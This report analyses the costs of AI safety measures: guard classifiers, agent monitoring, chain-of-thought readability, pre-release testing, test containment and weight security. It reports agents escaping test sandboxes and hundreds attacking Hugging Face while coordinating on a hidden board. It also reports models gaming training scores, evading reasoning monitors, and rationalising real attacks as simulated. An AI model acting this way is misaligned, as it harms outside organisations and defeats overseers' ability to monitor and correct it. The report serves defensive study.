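The team would also need data for every kind of danger it wants to block. Anthropic's rules, training conversations and test questions all concern weapons of mass destruction. A classifier for cyberattacks needs different examples and raises the same dual-use problem as refusal training. Covering more subjects also takes more compute. Suppose a developer guards four danger areas and each probe escalates a different 5.5% of the traffic. The larger classifiers would then read 22% of it, and the compute overhead would rise from about 1% to about 4%. If false refusals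 added up in the same way, they would reach 0.2% of queries, on top of those caused by the model's own training.

Finally, people have to red-team the finished system. Red-teaming Anthropic's system took an estimated 1,736 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost about $260,000, which is small for a leading developer but considerable for a start-up. Developers who use free tools still have to do this work, because the tests have to cover the system they run. Guard classifiers are an ongoing problem in Cotton-Barratt's sense, since attackers keep looking for new methods after the tests end.

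To save the last 1% of computing, a developer could drop the larger classifier and rely on the probe alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did, so the model would be somewhat less useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest building the classifier's signals into the way the model chooses its words, which might reduce both the computing and the loss of usefulness.

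### Why monitoring agents costs more

A guard classifier mainly protects the public from a model's users. A monitor for agents also has to catch the model itself doing something nobody authorised, such as leaving a closed test environment or tampering with an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the compute needed for such monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads.

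OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring. Activation probes check for worrying patterns inside the model. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and it can write and run code to examine the evidence, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For sensitive workloads, another automated check compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

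Much of the extra cost comes from the length of the material. The reviewer works from the same context that the agent had when it acted, which can run to many thousands of tokens, and it may need to read that context more than once. Suppose an agent's work fills 100,000 tokens. A reviewer that reads it once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens. A reviewer that checks ten times along the way, and starts from the beginning each time, processes

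10,000 + 20,000 + … + 100,000 = 550,000 tokens.

Caching makes repeated checks cheaper by storing the results of earlier reading. If tokens the reviewer has already read cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten checks cost as much as reading 145,000 new tokens, or 45% more than one check at the end.

OpenAI has been shortening the delay before its monitors raise a warning. In March, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a monitor that reviewed sessions only after they had finished. By October, OpenAI was checking its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to save space. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A chat classifier can stop an answer mid-sentence, but an agent may already have sent commands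 to other computers by the time a monitor reviews them. In September, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated.

Judging an AI agent is also harder. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any conversation, so a small classifier can learn to recognise them. A command that deletes files or opens a network connection may be what the user asked for in one job and a serious breach in another. Telling the two apart requires checking what the agent was allowed to do, which takes a capable model and a lot of reading. The March monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, whereas Anthropic builds its larger classifier from Haiku, a small Claude model.

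### Whether a cheap screen could cut the 20%

OpenAI already uses a cheap first stage to reduce monitoring costs. The system it described in August ran probes on every token the monitored models wrote. In October, the company said that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI had earlier named frontier training runs and internal deployments as its highest-risk workloads, so it pays for a full review where a missed incident would do the most damage.

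OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic its probes pass as harmless. According to Diario TI, this is because the company is still testing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes flagged 5.5% of activity, as Anthropic's do, the random sample would raise the share under review to about 10%.

In the best case, where the whole 20% came from reviewing everything, a screen that passed on 10% for review would cut it to about 2%. The real reduction would be smaller because some traffic already goes through the probes and the investigators' work on suspicious cases would remain.

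The larger obstacle is that a probe learns from labelled examples. Anthropic could write rules for weapons questions and generate as many examples as it needed. Nobody has a comparable collection for kinds of misbehaviour that no model has yet shown, and the random sample only partly fills the gap. If the probes miss a single incident, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If they miss 20 incidents of the same failure, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 64%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a new pattern of behaviour, but it is unlikely to stop the first incident. As developers collect more examples, probes should be able to take over more of the monitoring.

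Cheaper chips won't do much to lower the 20% ratio, because they reduce the cost of both the agent and the reviewer. The ratio falls only if the reviewer reads less or a smaller model can do the reviewing, but more capable agents may need more capable reviewers.

### What OpenAI pays for monitoring

The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't disclose what share of its total that is. If it were a tenth, monitoring would add 2% to the computing OpenAI uses for all its inference, and if it were half, monitoring would add 10%. A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the cost arises in internal research and that customers won't pay for it.

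The share has probably grown since. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Diario TI reports that it also covers some external use. Reserving expensive safeguards for a few risky actions helps a developer less as it has to treat more kinds of work as dangerous.

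OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At a 20% overhead, monitoring would cost about $120 a day for the median researcher and about $1,400 for the one at the 90th percentile. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices. But Codex traffic skips the cheap screen, so its monitoring overhead could be above the average.

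These chips could have trained or served other models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research.

The other remaining cost is staff time. OpenAI's most urgent alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people. One post on each of the three teams would take about 13 people, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. A large developer can easily afford that, but it could be a big part of a small developer's payroll.

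Whether the money buys real protection is uncertain. When OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the current system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the real break-in. OpenAI ran that test itself, on an incident it already understood, and Diario TI points out that no independent check has appeared. The September alert is better evidence because the monitors caught a live case, but it is only one case.

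### What readable reasoning may cost

OpenAI's reviewers depend on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors reading this text catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Current models were generally readable in this way, though not perfectly.

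A developer can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computing. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a finding from OpenAI's earlier research that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing in total. Suppose it uses half as much computing per token but writes three times as many tokens. The developer then uses 1.5 times the computing for the same answer, and the customer waits longer. These figures are invented, but a real increase anywhere near 50% would cost more than the monitors themselves.

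Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also require the developer to give up improvements. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's development choices affect two indirect measures of readability. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. The other is controllability, or how far a model can change its written reasoning when told to. A model that scores high on either measure could more easily keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

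Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers could avoid a particular architecture or training method and accept a weaker model. But they are very unlikely to give up better pretraining, so models' reasoning may still become somewhat less readable as models improve.

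Evidence from earlier in 2026 was more encouraging. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning only 0.3% of the time. In the study behind that report, reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in open models, the opposite of what the November work found could happen. The results may differ because they concern different models and training methods. Together they suggest the effect depends on how a developer trains, which leaves developers some room to preserve readability on purpose.

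The decline has reached a released model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told them to try. Astra was still less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Inc. Russia reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping the monitors. Such control is therefore a warning about what a model could do, but only weak evidence that it is hiding anything.

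Whether OpenAI chose this tradeoff is in dispute. The Next Web (2026) described reports that the company had deliberately limited visibility into Astra's reasoning to make the model more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed the reports, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

Competition makes such a race plausible even if the reports are wrong, because a company that gives up readability may get a stronger or cheaper product. About forty researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish standard tests of how readable their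 models are. Neither document is binding, so neither works as a common rule.

The tests cost little to share. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their test datasets and the code for their main score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The research reported in March came with a free suite of more than 14,000 tasks for measuring controllability. Other developers can now measure how readable their models are without inventing a method, but they still have to pay to keep them readable.

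If models' written reasoning becomes less readable anyway, monitoring will probably become more expensive. Reviewers that cannot trust the reasoning must rely on actions, network records and activations. Monitoring actions alone gave weaker results in Guan and colleagues' tests, and a probe detects only what its developers trained it to find. Investigators would have to reconstruct more cases from logs, which is the slowest and most expensive part of OpenAI's system.

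## Testing before release: what can be automated and what takes time

Developers test a model before release to find out what harm it could do and which safeguards it needs. Anyone can download software that runs such tests, but the computing and staff time still cost money, and some tests take weeks however much a developer spends.

### Choosing dangers and building tasks

A developer first decides which dangers to look for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that oblige the company to add protection. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A new developer can copy these lists, so it needs little more than staff time to decide which dangers apply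 to its own models.

The developer then needs tasks that reveal whether a model has a dangerous ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away a framework called Inspect that runs such tasks and records the scores. In January 2026, METR announced that it was moving to Inspect from a tool it had built in 2023. Free software removes the cost of building a test system, but testers still have to check how it affects the results. METR (2026) ran the same tasks in both systems and compared models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in Inspect. Two of the five models did significantly better in the old system, probably because they were sensitive to its prompts and tools.

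Tasks also need repair. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. It usually removed or revised a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error or there was an easy way to cheat.

Developers save a lot of money by reusing tasks others have built. In a post about a biology trial, METR (2026) puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, and then someone has to pay for a harder one.

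Making a test harder can require materials that are expensive to buy. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The flaws also couldn't be shared publicly, because a published flaw no longer tests whether a model can find an unknown one.

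AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, mainly to prevent misuse. Publication also weakens ordinary benchmarks, because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Other developers can use a published test for free, but it may soon stop being informative.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A plain question doesn't always bring out a model's full ability. Testers therefore try different prompts, give the model tools and wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that splits a long job into steps. This search for full ability is called elicitation, and seven of the twelve companies' policies commit to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares plain models with the best scaffolded ones on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. In late 2024 scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the gap has since narrowed.

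Many scaffolds are free, but each new model responds to them differently, so testers have to search again for the one that works best. They also have to repeat each task, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model.

The computing for one round of tests costs anywhere from a few dollars to thousands. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has forty construction-finance tasks, and five attempts at each would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. *EarthVerse* (2026) tests agents on problems about the Earth and natural hazards. At list prices, a full run cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $44 with the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ten runs with Fable 5 would cost about $33,000.

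That sum would be small for a leading developer, especially as it pays less than list price for its own models, but it matters to outside researchers. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 through subscriptions of about $220 a month and estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of any given level of AI performance has dropped sharply, yet the cost of running benchmarks has stayed constant or risen. This is probably because testers want results for the newest models, which cost the most per token and generate more tokens on longer tasks.

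Better methods can make testing cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains small classifiers to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three benchmarks, this substantially cut the steps and tokens used while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. It suits routine comparisons better than searches for dangerous abilities, where testers most want to see the rare run that succeeds late and unexpectedly.

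### Comparing models with people

A score is hard to interpret unless testers know how people do on the same task. METR measures how long people take, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, asks them to work as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

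Few long tasks have been timed with people. METR's January 2026 collection had 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than before. Its estimates for strong models are correspondingly imprecise. It estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes.

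Timing people on the other 26 tasks would be affordable. If three people each spent eight hours on every task, the work would take 624 hours and cost about $94,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. That is a minimum, because some tasks take much longer than eight hours and failed attempts don't give a usable completion time. Spending more also can't shorten a single attempt, so a 40-hour task would still occupy one person for a working week.

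Before the next model exists, testers can measure how long people take to complete the test tasks, and the results stay valid for every later model. Human timing is therefore mostly a development cost that one group can pay for everybody. This cost recurs when models become too capable for the existing tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it had to build much longer ones.

Expert red-teaming, which took 1,736 hours for Anthropic's classifiers, has to start again with each model and takes more work as safeguards improve. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the harder one. AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

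### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks measure the knowledge a model can provide, but an attacker would also have to carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do this in a real laboratory. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers.

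Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

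So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size calculation shows that an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 500 participants, more than three times as many as the trial had.

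METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four worked on it for over a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, in August. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost six months after the last session and after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and note that newer tools make fewer errors on some of the tasks where participants got bad advice.

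Cheaper trials exist, but they don't test laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones, and found that AI helped them substantially. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Both findings are compatible with the laboratory result, since a good plan doesn't give a beginner steady hands or the ability to recognise healthy cells. A developer that relied only on the cheaper trials would probably overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory in mid-2025.

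The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so including another model adds little. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each, split among six developers, would cost each of them about $630,000. Sharing trials removes most of the expense, but each one still takes eight weeks. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a danger after release, which isn't possible once the public has downloaded the model's weights.

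### Outside reviewers and the time they get

Companies also bring in outside testers, who have less reason to be lenient. In the July 2026 accounts that Axios collected, some testers had days to study a new model instead of weeks, as before. Several testers often shared one access point with a usage cap, which ruled out large tests. According to METR's post, developers typically leave only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

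Shared tools don't fix this, because the developer decides how long to delay a release for testing and which testers get access. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers depend on developers to grant access voluntarily and therefore "have to stay on their good side". Raising a usage cap uses some of the developer's computing capacity. Giving testers another three weeks costs much more, because the developer loses three weeks of sales from the new model.

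Reviewers who work inside the company can start earlier. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, recommends in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that such reviews run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. METR has agreed to review Anthropic's security incidents for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI signed up four outside groups in November 2026. One of them, the evaluation company Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At $150 an hour, those 24 person-months would cost about $580,000.

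The fee is small for OpenAI, but sharing confidential information is harder, and critics say the company has held back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property and chooses which staff its reviewers may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complains that none of the reviewers can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such reviews exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

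Even generous access may not be enough if the team is small. After Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

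### Keeping a dangerous test contained

To learn how well a model can hack, testers switch off the safeguards that would stop it, so the test itself can do harm, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models escaping a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and breaking into other companies' systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Many were trying to work out how to pass the test. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

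OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI lost far more money and time to the incident than the test was worth. The company locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security and alignment work, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

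OpenAI later found that the system prompt and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. But testers cannot solve the problem by leaving those safeguards on, because the test then wouldn't show what an attacker could do after getting around them. Testers instead need barriers outside the model, as well as fair tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

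Anthropic began checking its past tests on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. A partner's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Tests by outside partners stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by 31 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days.

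According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a new classifier blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person, and the company now runs its riskiest internal tests in stronger isolation. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the run live.

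Other developers can copy these rules for free, but each tester has to carry them out every time. If live monitoring requires 20% more computing, as OpenAI estimated for its agents, a $3,272 run costs about $650 more. Employing engineers to harden and check the environment is probably a bigger burden. Large developers already have these engineers, but a small evaluation company or university group may not.

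### Whether AI testers and earlier tests could remove the wait

AI agents can do testing work that would be impractical by hand. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At five minutes per transcript, that reading would have taken one person about 380 working years.

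Automated reviewers still miss things. An earlier search by Anthropic, also led by AI agents, overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. For now, AI testers seem best at narrowing down what people should read.

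Testing throughout training could save more time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports it. The agents first posted on the board during a training run in May, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's assessments will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

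Early testing can also reduce the work needed to fix a fault. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed a model learning to game its training scores. The company went back to a version saved before the behavior appeared and lost three days of training. If it had found the behavior only in a final test, it would have had to repeat more of the run or release the model with the fault.

How much of the wait this removes depends on which parts of the test can happen before training ends.

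| Part of the test | Time it takes | What can happen before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Long automated runs | 10 to 34 hours of active work each in Anthropic's four incidents | Everything except a repeat on the final version |
| Timing people on long tasks | At least 8 hours per attempt | All of it |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 8 weeks of sessions, plus preparation and analysis | A trial of an earlier model |
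| Outside review | 8 weeks initially for METR at Anthropic, 4 months for Apollo at OpenAI | Most of it, if the reviewers work inside the company |

Automated tests can run in parallel, so a developer with enough chips could repeat them on the final model within days. People would need longer to read the surprising results and red-team the finished safeguards. A developer that prepared everything else in advance might cut a wait of two months or more to a week or two. The laboratory trial would remain a gap, because its results would always describe an older model.

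An older model's test results can be a very poor guide to how its successor will behave. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of part of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The newer models behaved better here, but nobody could have known that without testing them.

### When a model recognises a test

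Faster testing helps only if models behave in tests as they do in use. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to detect evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check in the table above.

In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts falsely told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that the systems around it were real, but it kept writing in its reasoning that they were simulated and continued attacking. Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof.

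The replication results are therefore hard to interpret. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions, they first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. On the real internet they might have stopped, or they might equally have convinced themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says it is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation, and describes building tests that predict real behaviour as an open research problem.

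More realistic tests would help, but realism conflicts with containment. A sealed environment without internet access gives a model good reason to think it is in a test. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 real internet access for one evaluation, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Some improvements take little effort. For example, Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access, so that the prompt stays accurate even if someone misconfigures the environment.

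Other remedies require access that most outside testers lack. To judge whether Mythos 5 believed its own account, Anthropic's researchers reran the model from many points in the transcript with altered evidence. They also examined its activations, which gave only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state. A tester who can only send prompts through a shared, capped connection cannot examine activations.

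## Protecting model weights from state-backed theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where most of the safeguards described so far don't work. Guard classifiers and monitors run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights. Removing it probably takes little computing, as adding refusals did for Huang and colleagues. Holding back a release doesn't help either, because the thief already has the model.

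Stealing a model can be far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. A developer can't take leaked weights back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Protecting weights makes sense only if the developer hasn't published them.

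### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing emails to armed break-ins, and defined five security levels based on the type of attacker each should stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes the resources that RAND assumes each type of attacker has.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
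|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days | Multi-factor authentication, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 professionals | Tightly controlled access to the weights, through restricted software |
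| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 experts | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary security practices that a firm can buy or copy, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what they require. At SL1, RAND advises firms to rely on existing products, because products built in-house are likely to introduce new weaknesses. The work at SL2 is to apply the basics everywhere.

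These levels still need staff. According to an older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people to a few dozen. At the $150 an hour used earlier, 36 full-time people would cost about $11 million a year.

SL3 requires a firm to change how its employees work, because a disgruntled employee already has access to its systems and buildings. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

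RAND's main chapters discuss lead times only in general terms. Some SL5 measures may take years, so RAND advises a firm that needs to climb several levels quickly to start on the slowest measures while finishing the lower levels. Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months in a scenario where a government gives the work top priority after a rival state has stolen a leading model. A company working alone would probably need longer.

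### A network that customers cannot reach

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with members from AI companies, data-centre operators and government, published a first draft of rules for the top security level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only the measures that firms must plan years ahead. It is meant for a developer close to automating its own AI research.

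Under the draft, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Encrypted lines may link the developer's sites. Each line has two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Employees can log in only from a secured room at one of the sites.

The public also cannot log in to an isolated network, which may be the most expensive consequence of isolation. If the invented firm had to keep its new model there, it would lose the extra sales it expected, about $10 billion a year. It could still sell less sensitive models from ordinary servers, and Thiergart and colleagues expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company. But RAND calls for more research into how to serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether a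 developer could continue to offer inference at all as an open question.

Incoming data also needs checking, because an attacker could plant text that corrupts a model during training or gives it malicious instructions later. All outside data waits in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the software flags. *Alignment Pretraining* used 550 billion tokens to train each of its fairly small models. If the software flagged 0.1% of that, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 27,500 hours to review it, at a cost of roughly $4 million. Thiergart and colleagues let firms review a sample instead. They also concede that no existing detector is good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker, so firms have to pay for research as well as screening.

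### Weights behind a slow connection

Within the isolated network, the weights stay in enclaves, which are smaller networks confined to a single site. Hardware caps the speed at which data can leave an enclave. This protects the weights even if every other defence fails, because a leading model is much larger than the text it needs to send out. The shortest time in which a thief could copy weights of size S through a connection with a maximum speed of B is

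T = S / B.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer wants a theft to last at least two years. The cap would then be

B = 2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 32,000 bytes per second.

English text takes about 4.5 bytes per token, so the enclave could send about 7,000 tokens a second. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would need about seven times that.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within the cap. The developer can strip out the model's reasoning before sending an answer, combine results, or have the model send only a plan, which weaker models outside the enclave then carry out. But monitors that read the model's reasoning would have to run inside the enclave, and weaker models may carry out the plan badly. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective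 and very harmful to legitimate use.

The cap is especially hard on developers that train one model at several sites. Each site uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the sites then combine their results. Each set of changes contains about one number per weight, so without compression it is roughly as large as the model. At 32,000 bytes per second, a single exchange would take two years. A connection fast enough to deliver it in a minute could also leak the whole model in about a minute.

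People must therefore carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day. A training run that normally combined its results every minute would then make 1,440 times fewer exchanges. They conclude that training across sites may be infeasible or need very different methods. If so, the size of a developer's largest training run would depend on the chips and electricity available at one site.

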